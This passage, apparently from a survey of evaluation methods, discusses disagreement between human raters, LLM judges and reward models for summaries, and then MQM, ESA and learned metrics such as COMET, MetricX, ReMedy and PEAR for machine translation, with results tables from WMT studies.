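A single label for each text can also make a judge look better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied short texts that programmers write, including code summaries and commit messages, which describe a change to a program. Six people had rated 400 commit messages from 0 to 4 on how well they explained the reason for the change. Their alpha was 0.69 overall, but only 0.40 on the half of the messages where their scores were at least 2 points apart.

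On that disputed half, GPT-4's scores had an alpha of 0.63 with the median human score, higher than the alpha among the people themselves. Part of that gap arose because the median of six people is steadier than any one person's score, and therefore easier to match. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, alpha was 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was not statistically significant.

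Testing a model judge only on items that human raters disputed also gives it a false advantage. Three people rated each code summary for how well it covered the content of the code. On summaries where all three gave different scores, the raters' alpha with one another was about 0, while GPT-4-turbo's alpha with their median score was 0.41 to 0.45. The researchers then tested a human in the model's place by picking summaries on which two raters disagreed and comparing the third rater with those two. The third rater had a similar lead. The first two were bound to agree poorly because the researchers chose summaries on which they disagreed, but the third rater's scores played no part in the selection.

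Over all the items, people usually agreed with each other more than the model judges agreed with them. When rating the content of Java code summaries, a person's alpha with the other people was 0.84, compared with 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Readers with different needs

The raters discussed so far were all trying to apply the same criteria, but real readers may want different things from a summary. A family doctor reading about a new vaccine needs to know what to tell patients, while a researcher may want the methods and statistics.

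For *Information Satisfaction* (2026), Cachola, Kriz and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who described their background and asked 140 questions in total from their own work. For each question, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 each wrote two summaries of relevant research, one with the reader's background in the prompt and one without. The person who asked the question compared the summaries in two pairs, then compared the winners, making 420 comparisons overall.

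No automatic score predicted the readers' choices well. Alpha between the scores and the choices ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, and scores that took the reader's background into account did no better. The test put the overlap metrics at a disadvantage because it used only the papers' titles as references. The LLM judges were Llama 3.3, which had also written half of the summaries, and a model with 7 billion parameters. Current LLM judges might predict readers' choices better.

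The evidence that readers want summaries tailored to them is modest. In a final between two DeepSeek summaries, the estimated odds of the reader choosing the personalised one were 1.86 to 1, a probability of about 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds runs from 1.01, which is almost even, to 3.42. Readers also shared many preferences. When they compared a DeepSeek summary with a Llama summary in the first round, they chose the DeepSeek summary in 73% of the decided comparisons.

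Cachola and colleagues argue that readers with different needs should disagree, and that high agreement would mean the study had failed to capture those needs. Their experiment can't test this because only one person judged each set of summaries. There is no way to tell how often another reader, or the same reader on another day, would have chosen differently.

### Training on agreement and disagreement

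Disagreement also affects models trained on the ratings. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) selected those of OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries that more than one rater had judged. Raters split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 chose the same summary in another.

The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four training sets of 2,000 comparisons. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread from low to high, and one was random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on other comparisons, and the model trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate. The table shows Kendall correlations with the SummEval experts.

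| Comparisons used for training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| For comparison: ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Gooding and Mansoor's explanation is that raters agree when one summary is plainly worse, so a reward model trained only on such pairs learns to recognise obvious faults. It learns finer distinctions from closer pairs, but very little from pairs that split the raters evenly. This explanation fits the results for coherence and relevance but not for consistency, where training on pairs with a spread of agreement levels did much worse than training on the pairs with the highest agreement.

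They then trained a small summariser against each reward model. The summariser for the spread again scored highest and the one for the lowest agreement scored lowest, but the only measure was ROUGE, which is a poor guide to whether people would like the summaries.

The experiment also could not separate careless raters from raters with different tastes, and a reward model can't do so either. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a technical summary and 40% a plain one. The reward model then learns to score the technical summary higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Under the reward with a KL penalty described earlier, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the technical summary by

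e^(gap / β)

With β at 0.05, this is about 3,300, so a model that at first wrote both kinds equally often would end up writing the plain one about once in 3,300 times.

The policy has learned to ignore the 40%, which is a good result if those votes were mistakes but a bad one if 40% of readers need plain summaries. The votes are the same in both cases, but asking the same raters again would help to tell them apart, since careless raters would often change their answers and raters with a settled preference would not.

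### Noise or information

Many researchers treat disagreement between raters as noise and try to reduce it with better instructions, training and selection, as OpenAI did with its labellers. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues tested 200 experienced crowdworkers in *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022). Excluding the 62 who failed an attention check raised the average alpha from 0.25 to 0.41, so some of the disagreement came from carelessness.

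Only 12 workers passed every stage, at a cost of about $43 each. Zhang and colleagues had them score how well summaries captured the most important information. The workers' agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.40, or 0.45 without one worker who had usually submitted scores too quickly to have read the article. Both values are far below the usual threshold of 0.67. The researchers had also selected workers whose answers matched their own, and they warn that raters can agree on wrong answers.

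Breaking the task into smaller questions may be more effective. In *LongEval* (2023), raters checked each clause of a long summary against the source instead of scoring the whole summary at once, and the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8. Averaging many small judgements cancels some errors by itself, but this method does not depend on choosing raters who agree or showing them each other's scores.

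Discussion between raters is weaker evidence. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three raters discussed every score on which they differed by 2 or more points until the gap was at most 1 point. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but the rule guaranteed a rise even if the original scores weren't mistakes.

The opposing view is that disagreement reflects differences between readers, and that a single score loses this information. Cachola and colleagues' results give this view some support. The ratings from SummEval's crowdworkers support it less than they may seem to, because nobody knows what the crowdworkers agreed about, and they had the same instructions as the experts.

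The reason raters disagree probably depends on the criterion. In SummEval, one expert's scores correlated with the average of the other experts' scores at 0.93 for consistency and 0.60 for relevance. Raters can check consistency against the article, so disagreement about it is mostly error, and better instructions should reduce it. Relevance depends partly on what the reader considers important. Instructions can make raters agree about relevance too, but only by having them all judge for the same kind of reader.

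Developers can keep both possibilities open by publishing each rater's scores separately, but few datasets allow the comparison that SummEval does. Narayanan examined 13 collections used to test judges, and only SummEval supported the full analysis of individual texts. The DICES collections also have separate panels rating the same texts, but a single model wrote them all, so they can't show whether a panel's scores distinguish between systems. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 include only the three closest ratings out of up to five, so researchers can't use them to study the strongest disagreements.

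## Professional translators marking errors

SummEval's crowdworkers gave scores from 1 to 5 without reasons, so nobody knows what they were responding to. Translators can record their reasons by marking each error in a text, and a formula then calculates the score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in translations from WMT's 2020 competition. The resulting scores placed every human translation, including two that WMT's own raters had placed last, above every machine translation.

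### From errors to a score

The method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), comes from EU research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a translator works through a document one segment (a sentence or a few) at a time:

1. The translator highlights each error. If a segment contains more than five, they mark only the five worst.
2. They give each error a type. The main types are accuracy (such as a mistranslation or an omission), fluency (such as grammar or spelling), terminology, style, and local conventions such as the format of names and dates.
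3. They give each error a severity. A major error may mislead or confuse the reader, or stands in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but does not change the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference.
4. A program adds up the weights of the errors, averages the totals of all the translators who rated the segment, and averages the segments to get the system's score. Lower is better.

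| Mark | Weight |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |
| Whole segment too garbled to pick out single errors | 25 |

Suppose the German for "The council rejected a new tax yesterday" is translated as "The council has yesterday approved the new taxe". One translator marks "approved" as a major mistranslation (5 points) and the word order and the spelling of "taxe" as minor errors (1 point each), so the segment scores 7. A second translator misses the spelling error and gives it 6, and a third notices only the mistranslation and gives it 5. The average score is 6.

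With these weights, errors in meaning usually count for more than clumsy English. If the source says that the council rejected the new tax yesterday, "The council approved the new tax yesterday" gets 5 penalty points despite its perfect English, while "The council has yesterday rejected the new taxe" gets only 2.

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best combined a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. They did not test whether readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

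### Two rankings of the same systems

The texts were 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, of which three were human for German and two for Chinese. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, and the same three rated all ten translations of a given segment. This produced about 42,500 ratings for German and 60,000 for Chinese.

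WMT had collected far fewer ratings, averaging 0.47 per segment for German and 0.86 for Chinese. Its raters used a scale from 0 to 100. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also had other professionals and a group of crowdworkers score the translations from 0 to 6, without marking errors. The table shows how selected translations ranked under each method.

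| Translation | WMT | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German: human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| German: human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| German: human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| German: Tohoku (machine) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| German: OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Chinese: human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Chinese: human B | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3.62 |
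| Chinese: VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5.03 |
| Chinese: DiDi (machine) | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |

Professionals who only gave a score from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost the same way as those who marked errors using MQM. The choice of raters therefore mattered more to the ranking than the error marking did. The two methods agreed much less on single segments, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5, and MQM showed wider gaps between systems of similar quality.

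Freitag and colleagues blame crowdworkers for WMT's ranking, an explanation that fits only the Chinese texts because WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators. The crowdworkers in the new experiment ranked the German translations in almost the same order as MQM, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.4 for WMT's raters. For German, the problem may instead be that WMT collected few ratings, especially as its raters saw different documents for different systems.

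However, the crowdworkers were much more lenient than the professionals. Their average scores for the ten German translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31 out of 6, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

Machine translations into German lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslations as the two ordinary human translations did. The human translators did worse on one type of accuracy error, adding information that was not in the source, perhaps because they gave up some accuracy to make the text smoother.

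Marking errors in such detail takes a lot of work. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a ranking close to their full result would need about 950 ratings per system for German and 3,700 for Chinese.

### Why a fluent mistake can win

Raters can notice a clumsy English sentence just by reading it, but to notice a mistranslation they have to compare the sentence with its source, which takes time and a good knowledge of both languages. WMT's crowdworkers could not do this for the Chinese texts, because they saw a human reference translation instead of the source. Raters who see only a reference may accept a fluent sentence with a subtle mistake and mark down a correct one that differs from the reference.

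*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters can spot some errors only if they see the surrounding sentences. For example, a translation that calls a female minister "he" looks correct to a rater who hasn't seen the sentence that gives her name.

Results from WMT 2023 suggest that raters who give only a score pay more attention to fluency. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared MQM with ratings on a slider from 0 to 100 for the same English–German texts. The human translation ranked clearly first under MQM but only in the second group under the slider ratings. About 60% of the errors that the MQM translators marked in it concerned fluency or style. Such errors are mostly minor under MQM but may weigh more heavily in an overall impression.

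Raters can also be too hard on a free translation. The "human paraphrase" in the table came from linguists who reworded an existing German translation as much as they could. It takes more skill to verify than a literal translation, which is easy to check word by word. WMT's raters ranked the paraphrase last, the crowdworkers fifth and the professionals third. Requiring raters to point to errors probably protects such a text, because unusual wording alone is not an error.

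### Which metrics agreed with the professionals

Freitag and colleagues then compared both human rankings with the automatic metrics submitted to WMT in 2020. The table gives average system-level Kendall correlations.

| Metrics and systems | WMT ratings | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| German, all metrics | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| German, BLEU, chrF and similar | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| German, all metrics, human translations included | 0.39 | 0.12 |
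| Chinese, all metrics | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Chinese, BLEU, chrF and similar | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Chinese, all metrics, human translations included | 0.43 | 0.16 |

Almost every metric agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human ratings did. Metrics that go beyond surface wording generally did somewhat better, although chrF, which compares surface wording, reached 0.8 for German. Only seven or eight machine systems were ranked, so small differences between metrics mean little.

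On the Chinese texts, the overlap metrics agreed more closely with WMT's crowdworkers than with the professionals, probably because both the metrics and the crowdworkers compared each translation with a reference.

The metrics' agreement with MQM fell sharply when human translations were included in the ranking, because the metrics did not score them highest. A metric that ranks machine translations well may therefore be useless for judging whether machines translate as well as people. On single segments, the average correlation with MQM was only 0.23 for German and 0.30 for Chinese. Developers have since used MQM ratings to train metrics, including *PEAR* (2026), which compares two translations directly.

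### Error marking without types

MQM requires translators who know its error types, and they are scarce for many languages. Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) as a cheaper alternative. Raters mark each error as minor or major without naming its type, then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks visible.

In one example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used a verb that means typing something in. The rater had to mark two words, because the wrong verb also required the wrong auxiliary, but still gave the translation a score of 70. A formula would have counted the mistake twice. Formulas also penalise length, because repeating a text and its errors doubles the MQM total without changing the quality. ESA avoids both problems by using the rater's score.

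Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 12 machine translations and one human translation from English to German. Bilingual speakers and translators did the ESA ratings, and experienced MQM raters did a new round of MQM.

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment, averaged over raters | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Pairs of systems in the same order as in WMT's MQM ratings | 94.9% | 94.9% |
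| Pearson correlation between two groups of raters | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Pearson correlation of raters with themselves two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Raters who marked a deliberately inserted error | 56% | 76% |

The MQM experts also earned twice the hourly wage, so an ESA rating cost about a third as much as an MQM rating. The agreement figures are weaker evidence for ESA than they seem, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the texts in a different order. The MQM raters were also more consistent with themselves by Kendall's correlation (0.21 against 0.15 for the ESA raters).

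ESA is less useful for finding out what is wrong with a system, because raters do not name the error types and they missed more of the inserted errors. They often lowered the score without marking the error.

The experiment also showed that MQM scores depend heavily on who marks the errors. WMT's translators had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new group marked 0.53 in the same texts. Both groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order, but two systems' MQM scores can be compared only if the same group marked both.

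### Several translations on one screen

A rater who sees translations one at a time can mark an error in one and miss the same error in the next. In the experiment with professional translators described earlier, Song and colleagues measured how often raters treated a shared error consistently. For Chinese to English, they did so 27% of the time when they saw the translations separately and 68% when they saw them side by side. For English to German, the rate rose from 45% to 79%.

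*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to as many as four translations at once. Raters mark errors and score every translation from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, with a description for each range. For example, 65 to 80 means the translation needs only light proofreading. Because the scores are absolute, a system's result is its average score, even though raters never see all the systems together.

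The main test used 97 segments translated from English to Japanese, including news, social media posts and narrated videos. It included nine machine translations and one human translation, plus two duplicates to check whether raters gave the same text the same score. Two sets of professional translators rated everything. For a given document, each rater saw a fixed number of translations per screen.

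| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Average gap between two raters | Average gap between a rater's scores for duplicates | Errors marked per segment | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Joint 4th |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 3rd |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations per screen, which took 31% less time than showing one at a time and produced the closest agreement between raters. Most of the time saved probably comes from reading the source only once. But some may come from less thorough work, because raters marked fewer errors when they saw more than one translation at once.

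The human translation moved up two places, but the order of the machine translation systems changed little. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised system, Algharb, took the top two places every time. The study has no independent standard for deciding which ranking is right, and it covers one human translation in one language pair.

Showing translations together can also bias their scores. A translation scored about half a point lower when a stronger one was on the screen. This effect is small compared with most gaps between systems, and it should largely cancel out when translations are grouped at random.

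### How often two translations tie

Good translations of the same sentence are often equally good, at least in some respects. In *FiRE*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three raters to compare about 1,600 pairs of machine translations for each of two language pairs, and allowed them to call a tie. The table shows how often a majority of the raters called one.

| Criterion | English to Chinese | Russian to Chinese |
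|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the source | 35% | 54% |
| Fluency | 38% | 55% |
| Consistency of style with the source | 70% | 81% |
| Overall quality | 16% | 22% |

These figures leave out the few pairs on which all three raters gave different answers. Raters seldom called an overall tie, because a difference on any one criterion can be enough to decide the overall preference. A single sentence gives a translator little room to show style, so the many ties on style don't show that it is unimportant. Language models were poor at recognising ties. On English–Chinese pairs that people found equally fluent, GPT-4o called a tie only 2.2% of the time.

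MQM also produces ties, because two translations without errors get the same score even if one is much better written. In WMT's 2023 data, 30.8% of MQM ratings contained no errors, while only 5.2% of slider ratings were the maximum of 100.

### Style, voice and pleasure in reading

MQM has a category for awkward style but no way to credit a well-chosen word. Critics object that counting errors therefore misses what readers value most in a novel, such as the author's voice.

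Automatic error counting seems to have this weakness. In the data from *FiRE*, one program had a language model mark errors and then compared the totals. For English to Chinese, it chose the translation that people preferred in 46% of decided pairs for faithfulness, but only 19% for style. Random guessing would reach 50%, so the program must often have found no difference in style.

Human error marking can also fail on literature. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, report that students using MQM rated nearly 60% of human literary translations as no better than machine translations. Best-worst scaling, in which raters pick the best and worst of several versions, identified the human translation 80–100% of the time. Inexperience was part of the problem, since more expert raters gave better evaluations.

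Professional translators may be able to capture style with MQM. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), they used MQM and an overall score from 0 to 100 to rate literary translations by 16 machine systems in seven language directions. Both measures favoured the same method of revising a draft, and the most reliable gains were in fluency, style and terminology. But the same people gave both ratings, so some agreement was to be expected.

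Ordinary readers are a better test of whether a translation is enjoyable to read. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, recruited 15 keen readers of fiction to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions by a pipeline of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each book had two readers, who read about 8,000 words of it in both versions without knowing which was which. In 19 of 30 cases, the reader preferred to continue with the human version, a difference that could be due to chance. When the readers later compared short passages side by side, they chose the human translation in 522 of 772 cases (68%).

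The readers also highlighted good and poor wording, and the good wording made up a large part of the difference:

| Highlighted words per 1,000 | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 108 | 69 |
| Poor | 43 | 101 |

Subtracting the number of poor words from the number of good ones predicted the reader's choice in 91.5% of cases without a tie. The close match is unsurprising because readers highlighted the words just before choosing. Still, it suggests that marking can reflect what people enjoy if they may mark strengths as well as errors. MQM would have recorded only the poor wording. In comments on the whole excerpts, readers praised the human version 12 times out of 30 for drawing them in, and the machine version 5 times.

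Automatic metrics did not reflect this preference. Two learned metrics, COMETKiwi and a version of MetricX, and an LLM judge designed for literary translation all scored the machine versions higher. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) cites a review in which overlap metrics broadly agreed with experts or readers about literature in only one of seven studies.

The readers identified the machine version correctly in only 17 of 30 comparisons, yet in 28 of 30 they believed the version they preferred was the human one, so their beliefs may have influenced their choices. They also did not have the original text, so they could not have noticed a fluent mistranslation. Two readers of the same book preferred the same version in only 6 of 15 cases, although they agreed on 64% of the short passages, and on 80% when both saw a clear difference. A reliable measure of which translation people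 enjoy more would need many more readers per book.

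## Translation metrics trained on human ratings

COMETKiwi and MetricX, which scored the machine translations of novels above the published ones, had both learned from human ratings. WMT has published such ratings for years, and developers use them to train four main metrics:

- COMET-22 uses a reference and has about half a billion parameters.
- COMETKiwi is about the same size and works without a reference.
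- xCOMET also marks errors in the translation. Its largest version has 10.7 billion parameters.
- MetricX comes from Google and has had up to 13 billion parameters. As Lavie and colleagues describe the 2025 version, Google trained it first on direct ratings and then on a mixture of direct ratings and MQM scores, with a label in the input to say which kind of score it should predict.

### Predicting a rating

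COMET and MetricX learn to predict the number that a rater gave. For each translation, the loss is

loss = (M − h)²

where M is the metric's score and h is the human rating. A prediction that is 10 points off costs 100, and one that is 20 points off costs 400.

Raters often disagree, which makes their scores an unreliable training target. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) cites Kendall correlations of only 0.2 to 0.45 between the translators who produced WMT's MQM scores. Suppose a strict rater gives two translations of one text 60 and 50, and a lenient rater gives two equally good translations of another text 90 and 80. The metric has no information about the rater, so its best predictions are 75 and 65 for both texts, and each is 15 points off. Most of the loss then comes from the difference in strictness between raters. The metric may also reduce its loss by learning an irrelevant pattern,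 such as that legal texts get low scores, if the strict rater happened to work on legal texts.

Developers can adjust the ratings for how strict each rater is, as in the TED talk experiment, but Tan and Monz report that this helps MetricX only on single translations and can make it worse at ranking systems. One possible reason is that some raters gave low scores on average because they saw mostly bad translations.

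### Learning which translation is better

ReMedy uses the reward model's loss instead. Tan and Monz take two translations of the same source, mark the one with the higher human rating as better, and train the metric on

loss = −log σ(r_better − r_worse − m)

The only new term is the margin, m, which is the difference between the two human ratings. If the metric scores the better translation 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31 without a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69, and the gap between the scores must grow to 2 points to bring it back to 0.31. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart when the human ratings differ more.

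In the example above, both raters put the better translation 10 points ahead, so their pairs agree even though their ratings differ. This works only if the same person rated both translations. If the strict rater had scored the better one (60) and the lenient rater the worse one (80), the pair would rank the worse translation higher. Pairs also do not remove random errors. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points, two translations that are really 10 points apart will be ranked in the wrong order about a third of the time.

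The loss depends only on gaps between scores, so it doesn't limit their size, and at first they grew to an average of 17. Tan and Monz added a penalty for scores above 3 or below −3, equal to a tenth of the squared excess, so a score of 5 adds 0.4 to the loss. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised accuracy on systems from 79.6% to 90.9% and on single translations from 52.2% to 54.9%. The margin had a much smaller effect, raising accuracy on single translations by 0.3 points and lowering it on systems by 1.1.

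The table shows results on WMT's 2022 MQM ratings for three language pairs. Each figure is the percentage of pairs that the metric ordered as the raters did, comparing either two systems or two single translations. For single translations, a correctly predicted tie also counts.

| Metric | Parameters | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, one model | 0.5B | 82.8 | 54.5 |
| ReMedy, same base model | 0.5B | 85.8 | 55.4 |
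| COMET-22, five models combined | 5 × 0.5B | 83.9 | 57.3 |
| MetricX | 13B | 85.0 | 58.8 |
| PaLM 2, trained on ratings | not published | 87.6 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | not published | 89.8 | 55.6 |
| PaLM, prompted | 540B | 90.1 | 50.8 |
| ReMedy | 2B | 90.5 | 55.9 |
| ReMedy | 9B | 91.2 | 58.9 |

The largest ReMedy model came first in both columns, but it beat MetricX on single translations by only 0.1 points. Its six-point lead in ranking systems may owe more to its base model than to training on pairs. The two larger ReMedy models started from Gemma 2, a language model from 2024, while MetricX started from the older mT5. Models not trained on any ratings, such as GPT-4, also ranked systems well.

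The first two rows are a better test of the loss because they share a base model. ReMedy scored 3 points higher than COMET-22 on systems and 0.9 points higher on single translations. This comparison may still not be entirely fair, because COMET-22 was trained mainly on direct ratings collected between 2017 and 2019, while ReMedy's data also include MQM scores.

On WMT's 2024 MQM ratings, the 9-billion-parameter ReMedy reached 60.2% accuracy on individual translations, compared with 58.5% for MetricX, and matched xCOMET on whole systems. It did slightly worse than both metrics on translations rated with ESA, mainly on those into Hindi and Icelandic.

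In the 2018 experiment with TED talks, 5-point ratings improved a translation model more than pairwise choices did. The raters who made pairwise choices didn't say how large the difference between the translations was. ReMedy derives its pairs from ratings, so it can keep the size of the difference in the margin.

### Scoring two translations together

ReMedy learns from pairs but scores one translation at a time. *PEAR* takes the source and two translations together as input and predicts the difference between the translations' human ratings. If people gave them 80 and 65, the target is +15, or −15 when the translations appear in the opposite order. The predictions for the two orders should sum to zero, so a second term in the loss penalises the square of their sum. If the metric predicts +12 in one order and −8 in the other, the sum is 4 and the penalty is proportional to 16.

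*PEAR* has a cleaner test than *ReMedy* of whether comparison helps. For each size, the researchers trained a second metric with the same base model, data and settings that scored translations individually. Neither kind used references. These are results on WMT's 2024 MQM ratings:

| Method | Parameters | Systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation at a time | 0.56B | 80.0 | 57.2 |
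| PEAR | 0.56B | 80.9 | 57.9 |
| One translation at a time | 3.5B | 80.4 | 57.6 |
| PEAR | 3.5B | 81.5 | 58.1 |

The gains were about a point or less but statistically significant. The small version of PEAR also did slightly better than the individual scorer with six times as many parameters.

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that PEAR outperforms the largest reference-free metrics. After further training on newer ratings, the small version of PEAR reached 59.0% on single translations, ahead of the 13-billion-parameter MetricX at 58.0%. But MetricX was clearly better at ranking translation systems, with 84.9% against 81.2%, and had the higher average.

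Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so comparing every system with every other would mean running PEAR 190 times on each text. The researchers found that they could instead compare every system with one fixed translation, which takes only about 20 runs per text. PEAR kept its rank among the metrics even when the fixed translation came from by far the weakest system.

Some current LLM judges also rank translations better when they see two at once. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed better with MQM rankings when it judged translations side by side than when it judged them separately (73.3 against 68.0). GPT-5.4 improved slightly, and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed the same. However, Gemini found fewer of the errors that people had marked when it judged side by side (32.5% against 38.9%). Human raters in the contrastive ESA experiment also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations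 at once.

### Reward models and metrics

ReMedy's loss is almost the same as the one OpenAI used for summaries in 2020, and both models predict how well people will like a text. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers have been solving this problem twice, under different names. He examined up to 300 papers per field and year and found that less than 10% of citations were between work on metrics and work on reward models. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, compared their reward model with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics that measure similarity of meaning.

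To show the harm done by the separation, Gehrmann used a reward-model benchmark that includes pairs of translations. The task is to pick the translation that people rated higher, and the hard pairs are those with similar ratings. The benchmark's creators had concluded from the hard pairs that reward models needed more sophisticated methods, but they had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann compared COMETKiwi, a translation metric that was three years old and has 0.55 billion parameters, with the two best general models. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

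| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse (32B) | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| COMETKiwi (0.55B) | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

COMETKiwi was the best at judging translations into Chinese and nearly the best at judging translations into German. It did badly on translations into English, scoring only 9 points above random guessing. Its average over all four directions was 68%, against 72% for GPT-4o. COMETKiwi is 58 times smaller than Aya Expanse and should have been among the baselines, although these results don't show that the old metric is better overall.

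In Gehrmann's second experiment, LLM judges followed the same instructions as human raters to decide whether an article supported its summary. A dedicated metric, trained on ratings from the same collection, had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, compared with 0.50 for the best LLM judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same answer 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. The two models may therefore share tendencies that people do not have.

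### From BLEU to learned metrics

WMT tests metrics against new human ratings every year. The subtitle of its 2022 report began "Stop using BLEU", because learned metrics had proved better and more robust. The difference can be large on deliberately flawed translations, such as those in ACES, which pairs each incorrect translation with a correct one. Tan and Monz report that when the incorrect translation was more specific than the source, BLEU scored it higher than the correct one about 92% of the time, and COMET-22 did so about 15% of the time.

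The same tests included incorrect translations that were in the wrong language. COMET-22 scored the correct translation higher in only about a third of these cases, while BLEU did so in more than 80%. A metric that compares meaning across languages can give a high score to a translation that has the right meaning but is in the wrong language.

In 2023, GPT-4, prompted to mark errors, ranked translation systems better than any learned metric, scoring 94.5% on the MQM data against 92.8% for xCOMET. xCOMET did better on single translations, with 57.7% against 55.2%.

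### The upset of 2025

In 2025, WMT used harder source texts, paragraphs instead of sentences, and 16 language pairs. The table shows averages for the 14 pairs that had references.

| Metric | Systems | Systems probably not tuned on metrics | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
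| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 | 0.484 |
| Control that reads only the source | 0.509 | 0.495 | 0.193 |

The system-level figures are soft pairwise accuracies. For each pair of systems, WMT calculates one p-value from the human ratings and another from the metric's scores. It then averages the difference between the two p-values across all pairs and subtracts the result from 1. A metric scores 1 if its p-values match those from the human ratings for every pair, and about 0.5 if its scores contain no information about quality. COMETKiwi scored barely higher than the control.

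Some of the learned metrics' poor results arose because several developers had tuned their systems on automatic metrics, so those systems' translations scored higher than people thought they deserved. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems that had probably not been tuned this way, mainly general language models and public translation services, COMET-22's result rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756. Both were still slightly behind chrF. Lavie and colleagues warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

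The quality of the references also mattered, especially for the overlap metrics. Raters placed the reference well down the ranking in three language pairs and alone in first place in five others. chrF's system-level score was 0.15 lower in the pairs with poor references than in those with good ones, while COMET-22's was 0.04 lower. Good references may explain why chrF did well in some languages, but not why it overtook metrics that used the same references.

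The choice of texts may have helped chrF. To save human effort, WMT had people rate only the half of the texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Lavie and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

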